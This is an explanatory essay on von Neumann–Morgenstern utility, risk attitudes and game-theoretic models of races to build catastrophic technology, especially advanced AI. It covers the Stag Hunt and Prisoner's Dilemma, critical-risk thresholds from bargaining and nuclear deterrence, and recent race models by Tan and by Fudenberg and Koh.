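# Risk attitudes and nonlinear utility in games with catastrophic outcomes

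## Payoffs, utilities and a race with a shared catastrophe

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the choices of all the parties. It took its modern form in 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and strategists soon applied it to nuclear war. Researchers have recently used it to study races to develop technologies that could ruin the winner along with everyone else, especially advanced artificial intelligence.

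To build such a model, researchers commonly assign a gain to the winner, a loss to the loser and a very large loss to the catastrophe, then weight each number by its probability and add them up. Whether the sum describes how anyone would act depends on what the numbers measure. Dollars or points of economic growth leave out a player's attitude to risk, which von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities already include. Extinction is hard to measure either way, because it has no market price and people rarely face an explicit choice about it.

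### Expected payoff and expected utility

Suppose someone can have either 40 thousand dollars for certain or a coin toss that pays 100 thousand on heads and nothing on tails. The toss has an expected payoff of 50, the probability-weighted average of its money outcomes. A risk-neutral person ranks lotteries by that average alone, and so takes the toss. Many people would take the 40, even if they understand the choice and believe the coin is fair. They can be described as maximising the average value they place on the money. If that value is the square root of the sum in thousands, the 40 is worth about 6.3 and the toss is worth 5, so they prefer the 40. They would also prefer any other certain sum above 25 to the toss. Risk-averse people prefer a sure sum to any lottery with the same expected payoff, so they would also choose a certain 50 over this toss.

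The square root was a guess, but von Neumann and Morgenstern, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey before them, showed how to measure utility instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the method with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until she is indifferent. If that happens at three quarters, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75, which is also the average utility of the lottery.

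The method works only for a person whose preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. Continuity means that if A is the worst of three outcomes, C the best and B in between, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. A gain can therefore always outweigh a small enough probability of A, however bad A is. Many people doubt this when A is their own death. Independence means that if she likes B at least as much as A, replacing A with B in any lottery never makes the lottery worse for her. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, adds a fifth axiom that writers often forget, under which she cares only about the final probabilities,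 not how many steps of chance produce them. Some critics object that this axiom leaves no room for liking or disliking gambling as such.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if one can give every outcome a number such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average of those numbers. The numbers are her von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and the average is the lottery's expected utility.

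Her choices don't fix the zero or the unit of this scale. If Amsterdam got 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would get 4 and all her choices would stay the same. Temperature is similar, since we can use Celsius or Fahrenheit, and whether one reading is twice another depends on which we use. Comparing one difference in utility with another does carry information, but only for one person. Two travellers who both put Bangkok at 0.75 may feel very differently about the trip, since the three cities could range from torment to delight for one of them and from poor to slightly less poor for the other.

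As Stefánsson points out, a person who maximises expected utility is by construction neutral towards risk in utility. That person can still have any degree of aversion to risk in money. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern left open which lotteries a person should like, and the theorem does not settle that question, though it is commonly misread on both points.

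### Curvature

For money, risk aversion takes the form of a concave utility function, one on which each further unit of wealth adds less utility than the unit before. A convenient family of such functions has constant relative risk aversion, where a single number, gamma, sets the curvature:

u(c) = (c^(1 − gamma) − 1) / (1 − gamma), with u(c) = ln c when gamma = 1.

Here c is the person's whole wealth or consumption, not just the prize. At gamma = 0 the function is a straight line and the person is risk-neutral. Gamma = 0.5 gives the square root, apart from the utility scale's arbitrary zero and unit. We can see the effect of higher values by supposing that the person offered the coin toss starts with wealth of 100. She then chooses between ending with 140 for certain and an even chance of ending with 200 or 100.

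| gamma | u(c) | Sure gain as good as the toss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c − 1 | 50.0 | the toss |
| 1 | ln c | 41.4 | the toss, narrowly |
| 2 | 1 − 1/c | 33.3 | the sure 40 |

"Constant relative" means that multiplying her wealth and all the prizes by ten doesn't change her choice. If only her wealth is multiplied by ten, the figure for gamma = 2 rises from 33.3 to 47.6 and she now takes the toss. Any smooth utility function is nearly straight over stakes that are small compared with a person's wealth.

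When gamma is 1 or more, utility falls without limit as c approaches zero, so the formula gives no finite value for total ruin and the modeller has to choose a floor. When gamma is 2, utility also never rises above 1, however large the fortune.

### Preferences and equilibrium

In a game, the outcome also depends on other people, and a table of who gets what is not enough to determine how anyone should play. Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, describes a British television show in which two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each secretly choose to split or steal 100,000 dollars. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that person gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Stealing never earns Sarah less than splitting, so she should steal if she cares only about her own money. But if she likes an equal split best, and would rather Steven went home with something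 than nobody did, she should split. Bonanno calls the table alone a game-frame, and calls it a game only when the players' preferences are included.

A player's best reply is the action with the highest expected utility given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's action is a best reply to the others' actions, so no player can gain by changing only their own action. One action strictly dominates another if it does better whatever the others do. A player with an action that strictly dominates all the alternatives can choose it without predicting what the others will do. *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium* (Crescenzi, 2025) derives Nash equilibrium from four axioms, including that a combination of dominant actions is always a solution and that strictly dominated actions never affect a solution.

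A ranking of the cells in the table is enough to find the best replies if each cell holds a sure outcome, but not if the cells hold lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3 and beats an even chance of 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. If the best outcome is renumbered from 5 to 10, the ranking of outcomes stays the same, but the second lottery now averages 5 and wins. A game with a possible catastrophe has lotteries in nearly every cell, so the sizes of the numbers matter.

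### The race game

Two sides, which may be states or firms, each decide whether to build a dangerous technology or to pause. This game slightly generalises one from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong about superintelligent AI. If both pause, each gets 0. If either builds, a catastrophe follows with probability q, and both players lose D regardless of who built. If there is no catastrophe, the side that finishes first gets W and the other gets L, which is lower than W and usually negative. When both build, each has a half chance of finishing first. The probability q is a player's own estimate, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory to choices that rest on such estimates.

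One side's payoffs are then as follows, and the other side's mirror them.

| | Other side pauses | Other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | (1 − q)L − qD |
| Build | (1 − q)W − qD | (1 − q)(W + L)/2 − qD |

Suppose the other side builds. The danger is there anyway, and by building too a player exchanges certain defeat for an even chance of victory, so building is the best reply at any q below 1. If the other side pauses, the answer depends on q. Building alone is better than mutual pausing as long as (1 − q)W is larger than qD. Setting the two equal and solving for q gives the critical probability:

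q* = W / (W + D).

If the catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, q* is 50%. If it is 9 times as bad, q* is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, q* is 1%. q* does not depend on L, however bad defeat would be, because a side that builds alone cannot lose the race.

Below q*, building dominates. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does, so both race. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if both would rather pause together, and a Deadlock if both prefer the race to mutual pausing. A Deadlock requires q to be below (W + L)/(W + L + 2D), which is possible only if the winner gains more than the loser loses. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* sets L equal to −W in its main model, so Deadlock cannot occur there. Each round of the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is a Deadlock, but the race as a whole becomes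 a Prisoner's Dilemma if the accumulated risk is large enough.

Above q* the game is a Stag Hunt, after the story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Pausing is the best reply to pausing and building is the best reply to building, so there are two equilibria, and both sides prefer the one in which they pause. With W = 10, L = −4 and D = 90, which puts q* at 10%, all three forms appear as q rises:

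| q | Build alone | Both pause | Both build | Pause alone | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.00 | 0 | 1.14 | −5.72 | Deadlock |
| 5% | 5.00 | 0 | −1.65 | −8.30 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 20% | −10.00 | 0 | −15.60 | −21.20 | Stag Hunt |

In a Stag Hunt, each side still has to trust the other to pause. At q = 20%, a side should pause if it thinks the other is at least 36% likely to do so. At 12%, not far above q*, the required probability is about 75%. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes mutual defection as the less risky equilibrium of a Stag Hunt, but with these numbers that is true only when q is below about 16%. L does matter here, because the worse defeat is, the more confident a side must be that the other will pause.

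Nuclear standoffs can have the same payoff structure. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives each side 0 if neither strikes, −2 if it strikes alone, −5 if only the other side strikes, and −4 if both strike. Neither side wants to attack a peaceful opponent, but each would rather strike than wait if it expects an attack.

The race game depends heavily on the assumption that a second builder adds no danger. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Conitzer (2026) analyses a similar choice, whether to let AI systems design their own successors. Whoever goes ahead gains 1, but going ahead causes an expected damage of r to both players. If a second project adds no risk, r = 3/2 produces a Stag Hunt. If each project adds its own r, holding back is dominant at r = 3/2, while r = 3/4 gives a Prisoner's Dilemma and at r = 1/4 both players gain when both go ahead. Conitzer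 suspects that the right model lies somewhere between these two.

Conitzer's r is a probability multiplied by a loss, so we need to know the unit of the loss. The same goes for W, L and D. They might be measured in money or something close to it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), for example, compares the outcomes of a race between the United States and China by economic growth. With payoffs like these, W/(W + D) is the right threshold for a risk-neutral player and generally the wrong one for anybody else. If the payoffs are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the formula holds for anyone who satisfies the axioms, however cautious. But q* is then the same kind of measurement as the one with the three holidays, because it is the probability of catastrophe at which a gamble between victory and ruin is exactly as good as the status quo. So we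 cannot know D in utilities without already knowing something about which gambles the player would accept.

It is also unclear whose utilities W, L and D are. A head of government, a company's board and the population that would die with them could each have a different D. The race game gives both sides the same W, L and D, although utilities of different people share no common unit. For q*, equal entries need only mean that D is the same multiple of W for both sides, not that both would suffer equally. But this implies that both would run the same risk of ruin to win, which could easily be false of two particular decision-makers.

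## The view that game payoffs already contain attitudes to risk

One objection to the race game is that real leaders are cautious, so averaging the entries makes building look better than it would to them. Game theorists' standard answer is that the entries are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so a cautious leader has different entries from a bold one. On this view, if the table still makes building too attractive, the modeller has put in the wrong numbers and should correct them, but can still average them.

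Luce and Raiffa's early textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957) treats a version of the objection as a fallacy. Suppose four outcomes have utilities of 10, 7, 5 and 2 for some person. An even chance of 7 or 5 averages 6, and so does an even chance of 10 or 2. She is indifferent between these lotteries even if she is cautious, because the utilities were derived from her choices among lotteries and already reflect her caution. The fallacy is to expect her to prefer the first lottery because its utilities are closer together, which counts her caution twice. If she does prefer it, at least one of the four utilities is wrong. If the numbers were sums of money, she might well prefer the narrower lottery, but that would only show that her utility is not linear in money.

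The same answer applies to motives other than caution. Luce and Raiffa define a payoff over everything that happens in an outcome, including what happens to the other players, so it can reflect altruism or spite. The economist Amartya Sen argues that people act out of sympathy and commitment. The game theorist Ken Binmore responds that these motives belong in the payoffs, and that leaving them out is a mistake in the model rather than a flaw in game theory.

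This position is strong because it keeps the definitions of dominance, best replies and equilibrium the same for all players, and turns a vague dispute over whether leaders are risk-averse into one over which gambles they would accept. It also restored the idea that utility is a quantity. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts that some economists had wanted to keep only the ranking of outcomes, until Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that we can learn more than a ranking from choices made under uncertainty.

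### Filling in the table

The choice between Bangkok and a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam was a standard gamble. For the race game, we offer a player the status quo for certain, or a lottery that brings the catastrophe with probability q and victory otherwise. We then raise q until the player is indifferent, which happens at q*. Rearranging the earlier formula for q* then gives the ratio:

D/W = (1 − q*) / q*.

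A player who is indifferent at a 10% risk of catastrophe has a ratio D/W of 9, and one who is indifferent at 2% has a ratio of 49. A second gamble gives the value of defeat, L. If a player is indifferent between losing the race for certain and a gamble with probability r of catastrophe and the status quo otherwise, then L = −rD. The entries used earlier, W = 10, L = −4 and D = 90, describe someone who would accept up to a 10% risk of catastrophe to win and who finds certain defeat as bad as a 4.4% risk of catastrophe.

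We don't need to know why she gives these answers, because they reflect her reasons, whatever those are. She may think that victory would add little to what she has, or she may feel responsible for other people's lives.

But the payoffs are derived from her preferences. Saying that the catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good is another way of reporting that she would refuse an 11% risk, so it can't explain why she refuses. From the first gamble alone, we can't predict anything she hasn't already told us, and the table becomes useful only when we ask about other situations. We can work out from her two answers that she would prefer an even race to mutual pausing only if q were below 3.2%. We can also work out how far she would have to trust the other side before pausing.

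The ratios of 1, 9 and 99 used earlier come from the August 2026 post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which disputes the claim that an agreement not to build superintelligence would be feasible only if the probability of doom were well above 50%. That claim requires the catastrophe to be no worse than victory is good. The post calls a ratio of 9 conservative, because the catastrophe means a complete loss of human control over the future and probably extinction, and it considers 99 plausible. It cites estimates of doom of 10% or more from Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both run AI companies, and concludes that cooperation should be possible given the company heads' own views.

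The probabilities came from the executives, but the post's author chose the ratio between how bad the catastrophe is and how good victory is. One reader commented that victory might be at least as good as the catastrophe is bad for someone who expects victory to settle how all the resources of the universe are used. The reader added that superintelligence could let someone live almost forever instead of dying of old age. The author doubted that people in government think about life extension in this context, but accepted that the heads of AI companies very well might. If such a person thought the catastrophe only half as bad as victory is good, q* would be 67%.

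### Critical risk in crisis bargaining

The same threshold appeared in economics long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen studied two parties who have each made an offer. Either can accept the other's offer or insist on its own and risk a breakdown. The greatest risk of breakdown that a party would run, its critical risk, is

(own offer − other's offer) / (own offer − breakdown),

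where each term is that party's utility. If its own offer is victory, the other's offer is the status quo and the breakdown is the catastrophe, the formula becomes W/(W + D). So q* is a critical risk.

Zeuthen supposed that the party with the lower critical risk would make the next concession. Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, restated this theory in modern utility terms. If we set each party's utility from a breakdown at 0, algebra shows that the party with the lower critical risk always has the offer with the smaller product of the two utilities. The concessions therefore lead to the settlement with the largest product. Bishop (1964), in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*, explains that the mathematician John Nash had reached the same settlement in a different way.

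A player's attitude to risk can change the result even when the payoffs already contain it. In a simple model by Rasmusen (2020), two bargainers choose how tough to be, and greater toughness always makes a breakdown more likely. The more risk-averse bargainer gets the smaller share.

Daniel Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, used a critical risk to study nuclear deterrence. Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, considered a Soviet leadership that can wait or launch a surprise attack. If it waits, the result is either no war or a war in which the United States strikes first. The critical risk is the probability of an American attack at which the Soviet leaders would be indifferent between waiting and striking:

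(no war − striking first) / (no war − being struck first).

Ellsberg specified that the payoffs are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities but gave no figures for them. Suppose the Soviet leaders assign a utility of 100 to peace, 40 to striking first and 0 to being struck first. They would then strike only if they thought an American attack was more than 60% likely.

Ellsberg expected that placing poorly protected American missiles in Europe would make an American first strike much more damaging, but would make little difference to a well-planned Soviet attack, which could destroy most of the missiles on the ground. If the Soviet payoff for being struck first falls from 0 to −50, the critical risk falls to 60/150, or 40%. The missiles would make the Soviet leaders more willing to attack on mere suspicion, and would probably also make them more suspicious. Missile submarines are hard to destroy,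 so they would make striking first less attractive. If the Soviet payoff for striking first fell from 40 to 10, and the payoff for being struck first were 0 again, the critical risk would rise to 90%.

Ellsberg could say which weapons were dangerous without knowing anyone's utilities precisely, because making the worst outcome worse always lowers the critical risk as long as the Soviet leaders like peace best and being struck first least. He described the Soviet figures as American estimates, held without perfect confidence. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a 1959 lecture on threats and ultimatums later published by RAND, concludes that successful blackmail is an art because the victim's payoffs and risks are subjective.

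### Money gambles and other gambles

The economist David Friedman, in *Why Risk Aversion Isn't*, gives a reason to think that we cannot work out D/W from economists' many estimates of how people treat gambles over money. He compares a job that pays $60,000 a year with one that is equally likely to pay $20,000 or $100,000. Most people would prefer the first, other things being equal. People buy the more important things first, so the dollars between $20,000 and $60,000 matter more to them than the dollars between $60,000 and $100,000. Friedman thinks risk aversion is just this falling marginal value of money.

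He then imagines a patient with a disease that will kill her in fifteen years. An operation would give her thirty years, but it has a 50% chance of killing her immediately. She most wants to have children and raise them, which takes longer than fifteen years. She therefore values the second fifteen years more than the first and chooses the operation, even though she may be very risk-averse about money. By this argument, we can't infer how much risk of catastrophe a leader would accept from how cautious the leader is with money. An executive who hopes to escape ageing is in much the same position as the patient.

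Friedman is probably right about large sums, but his explanation doesn't fit small bets. *Risk aversion does not explain people’s betting behaviours* gives the example of an even chance of winning or losing 100 dollars. Someone with 100,000 dollars and logarithmic utility would pay only about five cents to avoid this bet. If they want several dollars to accept it, the falling marginal value of money cannot be the main reason.

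Luce and Raiffa had also warned against reading a utility scale as a measure of satisfaction. In their example, someone who dislikes gambling is indifferent between paying 9 dollars for certain and an even chance of paying 10 dollars or nothing. On the utility scale, losing the tenth dollar then counts for as much as losing the first nine, but Luce and Raiffa would not conclude that it feels as bad. If a dislike of gambling explains part of people's caution with money, that part might carry over to gambles with survival, a possibility that Friedman's account rules out. We cannot work out how large that part is from a utility function fitted to money gambles.

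### Where the numbers come from

So the modeller needs evidence about the catastrophe itself, which the theory does not provide. Luce and Raiffa acknowledged that, on their reading, the rule that players maximise expected utility is a tautology, because it defines what "preference" means. No behaviour could contradict it unless we had a separate way of finding out what people prefer. *Risk* raises the related difficulty that anyone who recommends maximising expected utility still has to explain why it is rational to obey the axioms.

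In a race, we usually can't infer D/W from what the players do. A side that expects the other to build should build too at any q below 1, however bad the catastrophe is, so players with ratios of 1 and 1,000 would act the same way. A player's decision to build is evidence about its ratio only if it expected the other side to pause.

Measuring utility by asking people about their preferences is also hard. In 1957 Luce and Raiffa thought that hardly anyone had managed to measure a person's utility function even in the laboratory, and they saw no hope of doing so in situations of practical interest. People's reported preferences almost never satisfied the axioms, and the same person sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Luce and Raiffa still defended the theory, arguing that a theory can lead to useful conclusions even if some of its quantities are impossible to measure in general.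 Movsisyan (2021) observes in *The Second-Order Impact of Relative Power on Outcomes of Crisis Bargaining* that models of international crises routinely treat a state's attitude to risk as a given.

Extinction is a harder case than most because nobody can learn from experience which risks of it to refuse. Andreozzi (2022) quotes Binmore and colleagues on the mathematician Émile Borel, who formulated a central theorem of game theory before von Neumann but decided it was probably false. If Borel could not see that it was true, they say, there is no point in testing whether laboratory subjects can repeat von Neumann's reasoning. Andreozzi concludes that if game theory explains human behaviour at all, it does so because people have had enough time to experiment. Bidders at auctions and firms setting prices get that time, but people facing a risk of extinction do not, so an answer to the standard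 gamble may be a guess that the person would change the next day.

Some people would also refuse to name any probability. Luce and Raiffa ask whether someone who prefers a dollar to a cent, and a cent to death, would give up the cent for a lottery between the dollar and death. Some sensible people would say no, however small the probability of death, and the gamble would then give no finite value for D. Luce and Raiffa took comfort that few applications involve anything as extreme as death, but the race game does.

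The defence also works only for modellers who use utilities as payoffs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed for most of their book that everyone wants money, and that money is identical with whatever satisfaction each person wants. They called this treatment of utility "opportunistic", since it let them concentrate on other problems. A modeller who uses dollars as payoffs makes the same assumption, so cannot claim that the payoffs already contain risk aversion. Suppose that a player has wealth of 100, which victory would raise to 200 and the catastrophe would reduce to 1. In money, W is 100 and D is 99, so q* is 50%. If the player's utility is logarithmic, q* is 13%.

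### Ratios and ranges

Defenders of the utility reading can reply that modellers rarely need exact utilities. Whether building alone beats mutual pausing depends on a single ratio, D/W. For any probability a player assigns to catastrophe, we can calculate how large this ratio must be before building alone stops being worthwhile.

| Player's estimate of q | Building alone stops paying when D/W is above |
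|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

The reply works well when the risk is high. Someone who puts it at 20% doesn't have to decide whether the catastrophe is 50 or 5,000 times as bad as victory is good, because either ratio makes the game a Stag Hunt. When the risk is low, some plausible ratios make the game a Stag Hunt and others don't. The physicist Arthur Compton's stated limit for the first atomic bomb test, a risk of about three in a million, implies a ratio of more than 300,000, while the imagined executive who hoped to live almost forever had a ratio of only a half. If the risk is 0.1%, modellers can report both results but cannot say which one applies.

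Classifying the game is not enough, because the trust that a side needs in a Stag Hunt also depends on L. In the earlier example with q = 20%, the required probability that the other side pauses rises from 36% to 67% if L falls from −4 to −40. So a modeller has to vary a second ratio, L/W, as well as the first.

Each side's choice also depends on what it believes about the other side's ratios. Luce and Raiffa assume that all players know one another's utility functions, which they describe as a serious idealisation. This assumption matters a good deal in bargaining. Crawford (1980), in *A Note on the Zeuthen-Harsanyi Theory of Bargaining*, shows that the theory's conclusions can be extremely sensitive to small differences in how the two sides see the costs of disagreement. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* gives critical risk a firmer basis by modelling a nuclear crisis in which the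 two sides have incomplete information.

The race game has the same difficulty. At q = 20%, a side with a ratio of 9 prefers that both sides pause. But if the other side's ratio is below 4, that side will build regardless, and the first side should then build too. If L is −4, the first side should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 36% chance that the other side has a ratio above 4 and will pause because of it.

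## The view that risk-neutral, money-valued payoffs are good enough

Several recent models of AI races measure outcomes in money or profit and treat the players as risk-neutral, so they don't need the standard gamble to establish which risks of ruin a leader would accept. Most people are not risk-neutral, but the assumption could still be good enough if the main results depend on who gains by moving first and who suffers when something goes wrong, rather than on how much anyone dislikes risk.

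Danger slows the race in some of these models but not in others. All of them use risk-neutral players, so attitudes to risk can't explain the difference. Most of it comes from what each player expects the other to do.

### A loss that cancels

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two risk-neutral states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do. The state that deploys first pays a cost I. With probability 1 − q the system is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader keeps the rest. With probability q it is unsafe, and both states lose D, a sum of money that stands for global ruin. The payoffs are:

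leader: (1 − q)(1 − S)V − qD − I

follower: (1 − q)SV − qD

The term −qD appears in both lines because the leader's catastrophe also ruins the follower. It therefore cancels when a state compares leading with following, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the choice. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Tan expects the winner to take nearly everything, so S is close to 0. Leading then beats following whenever V is above the preemption threshold:

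I / (1 − q)

A state without a rival would instead compare deploying with doing nothing, which pays 0. It would deploy only if V were above the survival threshold:

(I + qD) / (1 − q)

In the "suicide region" between these thresholds, a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. The region is qD/(1 − q) wide, so a worse catastrophe makes it wider.

Suppose deployment costs 10, a safe system is worth 20, and q is 20%. The preemption threshold is then 12.5, so both states want to lead.

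| D | Deploy first | Follow | Gain from deploying first | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12.5 |
| 100 | −14 | −20 | 6 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | −194 | −200 | 6 | 262.5 |

With D at 1,000, a state that deploys expects to lose 194, and it deploys anyway because it would lose 200 by following.

Two of Tan's formal statements contain small errors, but the conclusion still holds. Tan subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order when calculating the region's width, and the stated condition for the region to exist does not follow from the thresholds. If the follower gets no share, the region exists whenever q and D are both above 0.

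The probability of a catastrophe still matters, because an unsafe system wins no prize. If q were 80% instead of 20%, the preemption threshold would rise from 12.5 to 50, and neither state would want to lead for a prize of 20. This limits Tan's conclusion that a "warning shot" (a limited AI disaster) would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. The conclusion holds if the disaster only makes governments think ruin would be worse than they had supposed. If it makes them think ruin is more likely, they will want a more valuable prize before they deploy.

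The cancellation is also exact only if the risk is the same whichever state deploys. Suppose a state puts the risk at 20% if it deploys and 25% if its rival does. With D at 100, its preemption threshold falls to 6.25, and a larger D would lower it further. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium. The states that fear a catastrophe most then have the strongest reason to race, as long as they trust themselves more than their rivals. Under the same formula, a state that thinks its rival's safety work is better than its own has more reason to hold back when D is large, though Tan does not discuss this case.

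Sharing the prize weakens the incentive to lead. In the example with D at 100, the suicide region disappears if the follower gets 40% of the value of a safe system. With D at 1,000, the follower would need about 49%.

### Firms that can stop

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach a different conclusion about danger. They study two firms, each of which advances its technology at a constant speed until it permanently stops. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development carries a hazard rate, the probability per unit of time of a disaster given that none has happened yet, which depends only on the more advanced firm's technology level. A disaster reduces both firms' profits to zero forever. If both firms stop before a disaster, the danger ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

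The firms maximise expected discounted profit. Suppose a firm's future profits are worth 100 and another month of development would raise them by 3%. By continuing, the firm could gain 3 or lose the 100, so it should continue if the risk of disaster that month is below about 3%. This is the critical probability from the race game, W/(W + D), with W = 3 and D = 100. More generally, a firm whose rival has stopped should continue as long as the proportional growth rate of its profits exceeds the hazard rate. Its patience makes no difference, because a more patient firm values both the gain and the loss more highly.

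How fast profits grow depends on the rival, so Fudenberg and Koh derive bounds on how far the technology can advance in any equilibrium. The upper bound is the point at which a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and kept believing, wrongly, that the rival was about to stop. This belief makes further development look especially profitable. Once even that firm would stop, a real firm knows that its rival would see it stop and do the same, so neither has a reason to go further. The lower bound is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started. A firm with an active rival goes at least that far, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress.

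In one of their examples, two firms compete for shares of a prize. Better technology raises the prize at 30% per period, and a firm that pulls ahead of a level rival also gains share at 50%. Its profits therefore grow at 80% per period, and the upper bound is the date at which the hazard rate reaches 80%. If the hazard rate starts at 20% per period and grows at 40%, the lower bound is 1.9 periods and the upper bound is 3.5. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for a contest like this, both firms stop at the upper bound, and the probability that a disaster has happened by then is 78%.

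The firms could do much better by agreeing on a date to stop. When both advance together, neither gains share, so the only benefit to weigh against the hazard is the 30% growth of the prize. They would stop after one period, with a 22% probability of disaster.

The next table keeps the other values fixed and changes the initial hazard rate.

| Initial hazard rate per period | Latest stopping date | Probability of disaster by then |
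|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 | 83% |
| 20% | 3.5 | 78% |
| 40% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 80% | 0 | 0% |

So danger does deter these firms. If the hazard rate starts at 80%, they never begin development. The safer technologies lead to more disasters because the firms develop them for longer.

All this requires that each firm sees at once when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that learn of a stop only after a random delay. In their main example with delays, disaster arrives after one period on average, and both firms would be best off stopping immediately. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 periods on average. With faster news, both firms always stop eventually, but each would like the other to stop first, so they may overshoot. When the average delay is short, the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to it.

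A lack of trust can do more damage. Suppose news takes two periods to arrive on average, and each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops racing. If each firm thinks the other is less than about 9% likely to be rational, racing forever is the only equilibrium. Between 9% and 17%, stopping at once is also an equilibrium. Above 17%, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever, and at 50% the chance that they do is at most 4.4%. But at 50% there is also a 75% chance that at least one firm is the type that never stops, which makes disaster certain.

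Faster news can make matters worse when trust is low. If a firm will soon find out whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by continuing until it knows. When each firm thinks the other is about 8% likely to be rational, cutting the average delay in this news from 3 periods to 1 removes the equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately. Cutting it to half a period restores that equilibrium, because a firm that stops can expect a rational rival to follow quickly.

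### Racing and pacing

In Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so the firms can avoid all risk by keeping level with safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

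Suppose that a firm developing at top speed raises its own profits at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at 20%. Safety research moves at half the top speed, and the hazard rate is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety research. If both firms race, their profits grow at 20% a year. If both pace, developing only as fast as safety research, their profits grow at 10%, so pacing together costs each firm 10 percentage points of growth. If the leading firm slows to that speed while its rival keeps racing, it loses half of its own 40%, or 20 points, and gets nothing in return from the rival. These two costs divide the possible hazard rates into three regions.

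When the hazard rate is below 10% a year, both firms prefer to race and do so. Between 10% and 20%, both would rather pace, and pacing is an equilibrium, but so is racing, because a firm that expects its rival to race has no reason to slow down. Above 20%, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

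In the race game's terms, the lowest region is a Deadlock and the middle one is a Stag Hunt. No region is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because pacing is an equilibrium whenever both firms prefer it to racing. The firms can watch each other continuously, so one that speeds up can't get far ahead before its rival responds.

The dilemma returns if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's internal capabilities stay secret, and earn nothing, until it deploys them after a fixed lag. A firm can then build up a lead before its rival notices. With the 15% hazard rate and 25% discount rate used above, pacing is possible only if the lag is below about 4 years. If the hazard rate is 11%, the limit falls to about 8 months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by admitting outside evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems.

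### Why the models disagree about danger

A simpler model helps explain the disagreement. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline speed and an accelerated one. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophic risk. If only one accelerates, the other has a probability x, below one half, of being first.

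A country that accelerates against a baseline rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average but incurs the cost c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, the gain is 16. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when c is below 16 and a coordination game like the Stag Hunt when c is above it. If the rival is already accelerating, accelerating is always better because c drops out of the comparison, as D does in the race game when the other side builds. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a more recent model of two states that can race or pause, also yields cost thresholds for each combination of strategies.

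The size of a catastrophe affects a firm's choice when its rival would hold back, but cancels out when the rival will go ahead anyway. Tan compares leading with following at a single date and with the same q, so somebody always deploys. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm can stop and expect a rational rival to respond, so it compares continuing with a future in which nobody continues.

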